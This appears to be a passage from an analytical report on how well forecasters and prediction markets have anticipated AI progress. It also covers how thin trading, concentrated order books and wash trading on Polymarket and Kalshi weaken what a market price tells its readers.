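No AGI question has resolved positively, so nobody can fully score the forecast dates, but their history shows how much they change. Metaculus has asked two versions of the question since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* requires one system that can pass a Turing test, do well in two written tests and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets a harder standard.

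The table gives the median date for each question. The first two values come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The October 2022 values come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), and the December 2025 value comes from Manifold's *What will happen in 2026* (2025). The rest are from Metaculus.

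| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| December 2025 | – | May 2033 |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Between early 2020 and October 2022, the crowd's forecast date for weakly general AI moved 22 years earlier. A careful forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict, because their current forecast should already reflect everything they expect to learn. A shift this large suggests that the 2020 forecasters had given far too little weight to the possibility of fast progress, though the crowd also grew and changed over those years.

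The Metaculus crowd later became too optimistic by its own criteria. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was at one point October 2025, but the question was still open a year after that. Manifold's traders were closer, giving a 29% chance of weak AGI by the end of 2025. One of them was betting against it because the criteria included a video game and required a single unified system. AI can fail a question like this on one condition even if it is impressive in most respects.

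The median forecast date for general AI moved from April 2030 to October 2033 and back to April 2030 in less than two years. Someone using it to plan a research programme would have planned for about five years, then eight, then three and a half. The range around the median matters more than the median itself. In autumn 2026, the middle half of the crowd's distribution on Metaculus ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A programme started then that took six years to produce results would deliver them well after the first date but well before the second.

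The forecast on Manifold's main AGI market, *AGI When?*, moved later. Traders bet on the year in which an AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, and the market displays the expected year. That year rose from 2031 in about April 2025 to 2034 about a month later, 2038 by about March 2026 and 2046 by about May 2026. Metaculus's general-AI date moved earlier between December and autumn, a period that includes the same spring and summer. No obvious AI news would justify a 15-year delay, and the number of traders stayed at about 1,100 throughout. Part of the explanation may be that the expected year is an average, which a little money on the most distant years can raise a lot. Whatever the cause, the figure is not a usable estimate of AI timelines.

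AI researchers' forecasts of AGI have moved earlier too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports a median date of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to evidence or repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The current Metaculus dates are too soon to fit that habit, but this doesn't show that they are right.

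### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part made forecasts, argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions.

Superforecasters and experts in the field both badly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Superforecasters had given AI's results a probability of 9.3% on MATH (competition mathematics), 7.2% on MMLU (academic knowledge) and 20.1% on QuALITY (reading comprehension), while experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. For the IMO gold medal, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The averages over all four were 9.7% and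 24.6%.

These superforecasters had earned the title by predicting geopolitical events over short periods, and Hadshar notes that there was little evidence their skill would extend to technical fields or long horizons. The tournament results suggest that it did not extend to AI, at least in those years.

Strategists should not simply ask experts instead, because experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the tournament. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology as well as AI, but their climate forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, superforecasters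 expected 0.32 million, and the outcome was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts knew more about AI, or perhaps they expected every technology to advance quickly and AI happened to do so.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. Even so, there should be evidence that a market's forecast of a benchmark score is more accurate than extending the trend.

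The tournament's participants expected AGI much later than forecasters on Metaculus did. In October 2022, superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, and experts gave the same chance by 2046. The tournament's definition was stricter than Metaculus's weak definition of AGI, for which the forecast date was 2028, and looser than its strong one, for which it was 2040. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while AI experts gave 9%.

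How the organisers asked also made a large difference. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined in terms of AI replacing human labour. Yet about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Hadshar concludes that their views appear inconsistent. The institute found no link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so these results don't show which of the tournament's camps was right about catastrophe.

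### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts made one year ahead have been better. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. They were not typical of the public or of forecasters. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results:

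| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
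| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents thought AI companies would withhold high cybersecurity scores to avoid scrutiny. The answers to many AI forecasting questions depend on what companies choose to report as well as on what their models can do.

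The forecasts' accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The overall median was right because it combined earlier forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high because people overreacted to the news.

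The forecasts were least accurate on revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains a small part of the error.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 86% of the ranges contained the answer for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, compared with 76.5% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and 57.7% for revenue. Respondents were overconfident about revenue, the only financial question, but were not generally overconfident about AI.

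Even in a year of fast AI progress, forecasters with short AI timelines predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected human-level AI after 2030, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When a forecaster expects AGI is therefore a poor guide to how accurate their benchmark forecasts will be, at least over one year.

### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

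In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Because LEAP surveys the same people each time, a change in the median forecast can't come from different people taking part, as it can on Metaculus or Manifold.

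*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Experts made these forecasts in August and September 2025, a year before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. If the chance were the same each year, 60% over 15 years would imply about 6% a year. On that assumption, the typical expert would have thought a solution by late 2026 very unlikely, though a single early success would not refute the forecast.

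Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and about half from their disagreement with each other. A LEAP median can therefore hide sharp disagreement, as a market price can. Most of the forecasts were also far below those of AI company leaders.

One LEAP question had a flaw that market contracts could share. It asked respondents to predict whether the panel itself would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute at first presented the answers as the chances of each scenario. The two can differ, because someone may think rapid progress likely and still expect a panel of colleagues to describe it as moderate. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread the question, and the institute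 corrected its wording.

The most recent comparison is Todd's, from October 2026. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and scored the panel's forecasts, and others, against 18 months of events:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most people lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, most people lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
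| Length of software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it came out, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace overall, but its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

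Some of the rise in FrontierMath scores may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a score from September 2026 is probably not on quite the same test that people were forecasting in 2025. But the gap between 32% and 94% is too large for the corrections to be the main explanation.

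Todd's numbers would also support a harsher verdict on company leaders than the one he gives. He says readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders said would happen in six months would take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, a promise of AGI in three years would mean three to nine years, which is not precise enough to plan around.

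Public predictions also look worse in a broader collection. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor found that notable predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. They included a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and a claim that AI would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was 37.2%. Taylor points out a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot to happen. But selection also affects any ranking that picks out company leaders, or one successful scenario, after the event.

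### Capabilities, adoption and harm

The evidence suggests that forecasters have generally underestimated AI's capabilities, above all in mathematics and programming. They have not underestimated everything that AI might affect.

Before the current boom, an analysis published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found this split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications, and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

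Recent forecasts about the economy look more accurate than those about benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there have been none. The exception is AI companies' revenue, which nearly everyone underestimated. Evidently, these companies can earn far more than expected while the wider economy looks much the same, so a surprise in one should not automatically change a forecast of the other.

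The evidence on how well forecasters have predicted danger from AI is mixed, and it mostly concerns what models could do, not damage they have done. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and many doubted that models could meaningfully help people without expert training, but OpenAI raised that rating too.

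Taylor records a prediction that in 2025 AI would probably become capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, and judges it likely false. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold, but it rose by roughly half. A policymaker who had counted on public alarm to create support for regulation during 2025 would have been disappointed.

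Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows the same unevenness within capabilities. In January, its author made ten forecasts for the year, covering an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. By August, progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, and AI systems had scored full marks at the 2026 IMO. Progress in games was a little ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on schedule. Nobody had reported an AI planning a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, although many people would want one that could.

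The author adds that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The same selection affects prediction markets. A contract needs an outcome that somebody can check, such as a test score, and developers can train AI on tasks with such outcomes. Markets on AI will therefore tend to cover the areas where AI improves fastest. A strategist who uses these markets to judge how soon AI will run a hospital or a supply chain could easily expect it too early.

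### Correcting for the shared error

This record contains fewer independent surprises than it seems to, which weakens the case for moving every forecast of AI capabilities earlier. If one advance in training methods improves AI at mathematics, programming and computer use at once, a forecaster who didn't foresee it will be wrong on all three questions for a single reason.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose there are *n* questions, and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then only as informative as this number of independent questions:

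*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. With a correlation of 0.2, the 20 questions would be equivalent to about four independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI questions, but 0.5 is plausible for a set of benchmarks that all depend on the same few models.

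If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and it would be unreasonable to keep trusting them after such a miss. If the four were so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the rest, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but good forecasters occasionally make one. The corresponding figures for the experts are about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

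The size of the errors has also changed over time. Forecasts from 2022 were far too low, one-year forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, and forecasts made in the summer of 2025 for the end of 2026 were far too low again. Adding a fixed amount to correct for the 2022 errors would have produced forecasts that were too high for 2025, while trusting the median because it was close in 2025 would have produced forecasts that were too low for 2026.

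Todd suggests correcting for the S-shaped curve that benchmark scores tend to follow. On this curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so forecasters who think in percentage points will underestimate future gains when scores are low. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting for this and for the faster trend since 2024.

FrontierMath shows both the value and the limits of this remedy. During 2025, the score rose from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to 40.7% (odds of about 0.69 to 1), so the odds rose about 34-fold. Another nine months at that rate would have given a score of about 91% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But if the starting point is the 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, the odds only about doubled during 2025, and the same calculation gives 55%. Either figure would have been a better forecast than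 most people's. The choice between them depends on whether to count the sudden jump from 2% to 24% as part of the trend, which forecasters disagreed about at the time.

Market prices may already account for people's tendency to underestimate AI, because traders who know about it can profit by buying contracts on fast progress until the error is gone. Adjusting those prices based on old surveys might then correct the same error twice. The few market prices available don't show whether traders have removed the error, since Manifold's were too low for the IMO and too high for FrontierMath.

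General evidence on calibration and the record of AI surprises can suggest opposite adjustments to a market price. Le finds an average slope of 1.32 for prices more than a month from resolution, which would lower the probability implied by a 30-cent capability contract to about 25%, but the record of AI surprises is a reason to raise it. Nobody has scored enough AI contracts to say which adjustment is right. It is safer to compare the contract's price with an extrapolation of the benchmark's trend and, if the gap is large, to find out what traders know or have missed.

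## How much do thin trading and fake volume weaken a price?

When a contract's price differs from a benchmark's trend, its traders may know something, or there may be too few of them for the price to mean much. Volume is weak evidence of which is true, though people often rely on it because exchanges and newspapers usually quote it. It does not measure how much money would move the price today or how many people judged the question independently. Two people who trade the same 1,000 shares between themselves 50 times create 50,000 shares of volume, even if nobody else has looked at the contract.

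### The spread and the order book

The bid is the highest price that anyone currently offers to pay for a share, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell one. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Suppose a contract on whether an AI model will pass a certain test has this order book:

| Offers to buy Yes | Offers to sell Yes |
|---|---|
| 250 shares at 28 cents | 200 shares at 32 cents |
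| 300 shares at 25 cents | 300 shares at 35 cents |
| 400 shares at 20 cents | 400 shares at 40 cents |
| 500 shares at 15 cents | 500 shares at 48 cents |

The midpoint is 30 cents, which implies a 30% chance. Someone who buys the first 900 shares on sale pays $64 + $105 + $160 = $329. The cheapest remaining offer is then 48 cents, so the midpoint rises to 38 cents, and the last trade was at 40 cents. A reader who sees this jump might look for news about the model, although a single $329 purchase caused it. With 100 times as many shares at each price, the same order would not have moved the midpoint.

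A thin order book also gives experts little reason to correct a wrong price. A researcher who is sure that the true chance is 40% can buy 200 shares at 8 cents below their value and 300 at 5 cents below, for an expected profit of $31, which is little pay for an afternoon of reading. Someone who puts the chance at 31% cannot profit from any offer on the list, since buying at 32 cents and selling at 28 would both lose money on average. Nobody whose estimate falls within the spread has a reason to trade immediately. In the Polymarket contract on Anthropic's valuation described earlier, the spread ran from 62.7 to 68.3 cents.

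Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the order books of 600 Polymarket contracts in early 2026. The median spread was 4% of the price, or about 2 cents, for contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, and about 18% for those below 10 cents. At that spread, someone who bought a 5-cent contract and immediately sold it would lose about a sixth of their money, so small errors in the price of an unlikely event can easily persist.

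Dubach's results also show that volume is a poor measure of liquidity. Contracts with ten times the volume had only about 2.6 times the depth (the number of shares on offer near the current price), after adjusting for subject, price and time on the market. In the median contract, less than 14% of the shares on offer at the ten best price levels were at the very best prices, so even a moderately large order would have to be filled partly at worse prices.

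Dubach's sample was mostly cryptocurrency and sport and had no separate category for AI. The closest available figure comes from *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026), which analysed trades from November 2022 to April 2026. It estimates that trades in a typical science and technology contract took place about 1.2 cents from the midpoint, compared with 0.7 cents in cryptocurrency, 1.5 in politics and 1.6 in sport.

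On this measure, technology contracts are no worse than political ones. But the estimate leaves out contracts with fewer than 30 trades. It also leaves out groups of mutually exclusive outcomes, which probably include the bets on which company has the best AI model. In the Anthropic contract, a buyer or seller traded 2.8 cents from the midpoint, more than twice the typical distance.

Qin and Yang also estimate that, in the median contract, only about 45% of the price movement after a trade lasted. The rest came from a temporary shortage of offers caused by the trade. A strategist who sees an AI contract jump should therefore wait to see whether the new price holds.

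### Market makers that follow a formula

For markets that use a formula instead of an order book, the best-known formula is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The organiser puts up some money and chooses a number *b*, which sets the liquidity. If traders hold *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, the formula keeps a running total *C*:

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

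Anyone who buys shares pays the resulting increase in *C*. The price of Yes is e^(*y*/*b*) divided by the sum inside the logarithm, so it rises as people buy Yes. If *p* is that price, then 1 − *p* is e^(*n*/*b*) divided by the same sum, which means that *C* equals *n* − *b* ln(1 − *p*). Buying Yes leaves *n* unchanged, so raising the price from *p* to *q* costs:

*b* ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

If *b* is $100, moving the price from 50% to 90% costs 100 × ln 5, or about $161. The buyer gets about 220 shares, so they gain about $59 if the event happens and lose $161 if it doesn't. Moving the price from 90% to 99% costs about another $230.

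The choice of *b* also determines how much informed traders can earn. A trader who knows that the true chance is 90% can expect to make $37 by moving the price there from 50%. If the true chance is 60%, the trader can expect to make only $2 by correcting the price. Raising *b* to $10,000 multiplies all these costs and profits by 100, so pushing the price to 90% costs about $16,100 and correcting the ten-point error earns about $200.

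If the price starts at 50%, the most the organiser can lose is *b* ln 2, which is $69 in the small market and about $6,900 in the large one. A foundation that wants an informative price on a neglected AI question can therefore calculate its maximum cost in advance. The subsidy makes the price more accurate only if someone willing to trade has relevant knowledge or can acquire it. For example, no subsidy will produce an accurate price on a question about an unreleased model if everyone who has seen the model works at the lab and cannot bet.

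### How many people are behind a price

A contract may have hundreds of traders but depend on a few of them for nearly all its offers. Dubach measured this by squaring each wallet's share of the offers that other people accepted, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. The result is the effective number of wallets. If one wallet supplies half the volume and ten others supply 5% each, the squares add up to 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275, so the 11 wallets count as about 3.6.

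The median contract had about 32. One contract in ten had about eight or fewer, and the most concentrated had between two and three. The number of independent people may be even smaller, because one person can control many wallets.

Qin and Yang found that, across the whole exchange, 1% of the wallets that post offers accounted for 84% of the volume traded against such offers. The same few professionals probably quote prices on many contracts. If the prices of several AI contracts are consistent with each other, a strategist shouldn't assume that several independent crowds agree, since one trading firm's model could have produced all the prices.

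Large bets are also weak evidence of how a contract will resolve. Qin and Yang examined the first large trade in each contract, defining a large trade as one that was at least $100 and among the largest tenth of the contract's trades. These first large trades were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. Runs of three or more large trades in the same direction did no better than average.

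The AI contracts in the first section are small by these standards. The Polymarket contract on Arena scores had drawn $89,000 from 378 traders, an average of about $235 each. One determined bettor could easily outweigh most of the others combined.

### Whether more trading makes prices more accurate

For Asterisk, Schwarz compared trading volume with accuracy across the 5,703 settled contracts that he considered potentially useful, using each contract's price 7, 30 and 90 days before it settled. Among contracts that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume were more accurate on both Polymarket and Kalshi. Among shorter contracts, he found no statistically significant relationship.

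He suggests two explanations for the result for the shorter contracts. The busiest ones may be on entertaining topics that attract uninformed traders, and experts may need time to join in. Or high volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each, so the price reflects the judgment of only a few traders.

The result for long contracts is encouraging for AI strategy, which needs forecasts months ahead. But it doesn't show that volume causes accuracy. Heavily traded contracts tend to be on events that journalists and analysts follow closely, and the extra public information could make the price more accurate even if few people traded.

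The accuracy of useful contracts improved until early 2025 but has not improved since, despite the industry's growth. Their total volume peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 US election and was about $466 million a month in early 2026, while the median contract's volume fell from $81,000 to $42,000. The mean in 2026 was about $1 million, so a few very large contracts accounted for most of the money.

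Schwarz's example of how a thin market can go wrong is Kalshi's COVID-19 series, which averaged $8,000 per contract. A contract on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week of December 2021 traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved to Yes. One miss at 3% proves little, but the series attracted little money even though its questions were regular and had precise criteria. Well-written questions on AI safety tests could easily have the same problem.

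Qin and Yang, however, found that contracts with wider spreads had better Brier scores in a sample of 1,019 resolved contracts. They think that obscure contracts attract specialists, while popular ones attract people who bet for fun. Alternatively, the obscure contracts may have been about easier questions. A wide spread is therefore a reason to treat a price as imprecise, but not to assume that the people who set it were ignorant.

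### Detecting fake volume

Some volume comes from wash trading, which means trading with oneself or with partners, without real risk, to inflate recorded volume. The main study of wash trading on prediction markets is *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University and Barnard College. Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could see which wallets had traded with each other since November 2022.

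One of their examples is a contract on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania in 2024 by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Two wallets, MAY175 and MAY176, passed the same 7,291 No shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, nearly always at 98.3 cents. Other people made only two trades during that time.

Pairs like this are easy to catch, but other fake trading uses chains of wallets or groups of thousands. Sirolly and colleagues therefore looked for wallets that rarely hold on to a bet and mostly trade with other wallets that do the same. Their method has three steps.

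First, each wallet's starting score is the fraction of its volume in contracts where it closed its position at least once, meaning that it got rid of at least 99.5% of the shares it had built up. Many honest traders also close their positions, to take a profit or to earn the spread, so using this score alone would flag too many of them.

The second step brings in each wallet's trading partners. The new score is half the starting score plus half the average score of the partners, weighted by how much the wallet traded with each:

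*x*ᵢ ← ½ (*x*ᵢ⁰ + Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ⁰ is wallet *i*'s starting score, *b*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of its volume traded with wallet *j*, and *x*ⱼ is wallet *j*'s current score. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. A professional trader who always closes positions but trades with ordinary bettors whose scores average 0.2 drops to about 0.6.

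Third, for each contract, the method picks the cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separates a closed group of wallets from everyone else, then flags trades in which both wallets score above it. If the suspect wallets do more than 10% of their trading with outsiders at every cut-off in that range, the method flags nothing in that contract.

The method flagged nearly 25% of all shares traded on Polymarket up to October 2025, and 14% of the platform's 1.26 million wallets. Flagged trades made up almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. They accounted for 45% of volume in sport, 17% in elections, 12% in politics and 3% in cryptocurrency.

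The likely motive is free digital tokens, which cryptocurrency companies often give to early users in proportion to their past activity. Traders expected Polymarket to do this, and in October 2025 the company confirmed that it would. Trading was free at the time and Polymarket did not check identities, so anyone could open thousands of wallets and trade between them at little cost.

### How far to trust the estimate

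Nobody knows for certain which trades were fake, so Sirolly and colleagues could not measure the method's error rate directly. Instead, they looked for other signs of common ownership. In one case, they found 1,028 wallets, linked by direct payments, that had traded $407 million almost entirely among themselves, with a combined loss of only $511. They traced the group's money to one wallet that had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within this group.

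The method missed other groups altogether. In one of them, a wallet sold about 12,000 shares to new partners and bought them back 280 times. It kept at least 3,000 shares throughout and only afterwards sold everything it held. The low figures for the summer of 2025 could therefore mean that wash trading had stopped or that the traders had learned to hide it.

The total also depends on the cut-off. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Sirolly and colleagues report 24.2% with the method above, 18% with a fixed cut-off of 0.99 and 29.2% with one of 0.9. Estimates for the 2024 presidential contracts differ much more. The research firm Chaos Labs concluded that about a third of the volume was probably wash trading (Fortune, 2024), but Sirolly and colleagues' method flagged none in the main Trump and Harris contracts. No cut-off separated a closed group there, though this does not prove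 that every trade was genuine.

Later studies give lower figures, partly because they count different things. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) applied the Columbia method to a narrower set of contracts. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a simpler test that picks out wallets with the equivalent of two or fewer trading partners.

| Study | Polymarket trades covered | What it flags | Result |
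|---|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | All, to October 2025 | Closed groups of wallets | 24.2% of shares |
| Fan and colleagues | Mainly geopolitical contracts, to September 2026 | Closed groups of wallets | 13.8% of shares |
| *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* | Purchases in contracts with two outcomes | Wallets with very few partners | 3.9% of the money paid |
| Dubach | 600 contracts, 28 days in February and March 2026 | Trades with oneself, and quick reversals between two wallets | Median contract 1%, highest 22% |

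Dubach's figure is a lower limit because it misses chains and larger groups. The 3.9% is low partly because it measures money rather than shares. Wash traders can create a high share count with little money by buying shares that cost a fraction of a cent.

Polymarket has also made wash trading more expensive by introducing fees, on cryptocurrency contracts in January 2026, some sport in February and most other subjects in March. Qin and Yang estimate that the fees reduced wash trading by only about 0.04 percentage points of volume in the average contract, while typical trades moved about 0.8 cents further from the midpoint. They warn that their method probably overstates the precision of these estimates, and they had at most a few months of data with fees. If the pattern holds, the fees have removed a little fake volume but also made it less profitable to correct a wrong price.

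There is no comparable estimate for Kalshi. According to Crypto News Australia's *Study Finds One-Quarter of Polymarket Trading May Be Artificial*, researchers could not check Kalshi the same way because the transaction data they needed is not public. Kalshi verifies its users' identities, which makes it harder to run thousands of accounts. But in September 2025 it launched a scheme that rewards trading volume, so its traders also have a motive to fake volume.

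### What fake volume does to the price and its readers

Wash trading doesn't necessarily change a price. When MAY175 sold shares to MAY176 at 98.3 cents, the two wallets together held the same bet as before, and nobody else had a new reason to buy or sell. Yash Kanoria, one of the Columbia researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. A price based on a few genuine bets can stay as good or as bad as it was, even when there is a lot of fake volume.

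The exception is a site or study that uses the price of the last trade. In a thinly traded contract on an American football award, one wallet bought No at 94.9 cents while a linked wallet bought Yes at 5.1. About a minute later, with no other trades in between, both began selling, with No at 98.4 cents. The last price of No had risen 3.5 cents without any change in what anyone believed. Fan and colleagues therefore removed suspected wash trades, and all trades under a dollar, before reading prices.

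The greater danger is that people trust a price more because its volume is high. In 2024, Polymarket's contract on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win the Romanian presidency became the fifth largest in its history, with 326.5 million shares traded. Traders paid only $2.6 million for those shares, and the Columbia method flagged 98.5% of the volume. Polymarket puts a dollar sign in front of the share count, so a reader would have seen a market worth over $300 million.

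The same contract may have affected Schwarz's results. In Asterisk, he attributes part of a November 2024 spike in useful volume to $327 million of bets on Romania's election, a figure almost identical to the Ciucă contract's share count. If his data include fake volume, it could hide a link between genuine trading and accuracy in the shorter contracts. A decline in wash trading could also explain part of the apparent decline in volume since late 2024.

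Outside websites have also overstated trading volume. Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025) explains that the blockchain records each trade once for the person who posted the offer and again for the person who accepted it. Many dashboards added the two, so a $4.13 sale appeared as $8.26. Paradigm invests in Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, but Qin and Yang's data support its claim. Removing the duplicate records cut their total from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion.

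Counting errors and wash trading can together make reported volume much larger than what genuine buyers paid. Suppose a dashboard shows $1 million for an AI contract, but it counts shares as dollars and counts each trade twice. Only 500,000 shares changed hands. If they cost 20 cents each, buyers paid $100,000, and if a quarter of that was wash trading, genuine buyers paid $75,000.

None of these studies gives a figure for wash trading in AI contracts. Qin and Yang report that the typical science and technology contract had none, but they report the same for sport, where Columbia's method flagged 45% of all volume. Wash trading is concentrated in a few contracts, fewer than 10% according to Sirolly and colleagues, so the typical contract is a poor guide to the total. The AI contracts most at risk are probably those on companies with almost no chance of having the best model, because shares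 in those contracts cost very little. Fake trades in them would inflate the reported volume for the whole group without affecting the prices of contracts on the leading companies.

### What to check instead of volume

The best first step is to add up, from the order book, how many dollars it would take to move the price five or ten points in each direction. If it would take a few hundred dollars, the price may reflect one person's opinion, and it makes more sense to look for that person's reasons than to enter the number into a plan. If it would take $50,000, anyone who knows the price is wrong by that many points can earn a substantial sum by correcting it, and the fact that nobody has is some evidence that the price is about right.

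Sirolly and colleagues recommend looking at open interest, the number of shares people hold. Passing the same shares around does not increase open interest, so inflating it requires new money that stays tied up. A contract with very high volume and little open interest is suspicious, although honest traders who buy and sell quickly can produce the same pattern.

The number of traders is less reliable than it seems because sites count wallets, and one person can control many. The largest suspicious group that Sirolly and colleagues identified had more than 109,000 wallets. How the open shares are divided is more useful to know, since a contract in which three wallets hold most of the Yes shares depends on at most three opinions.

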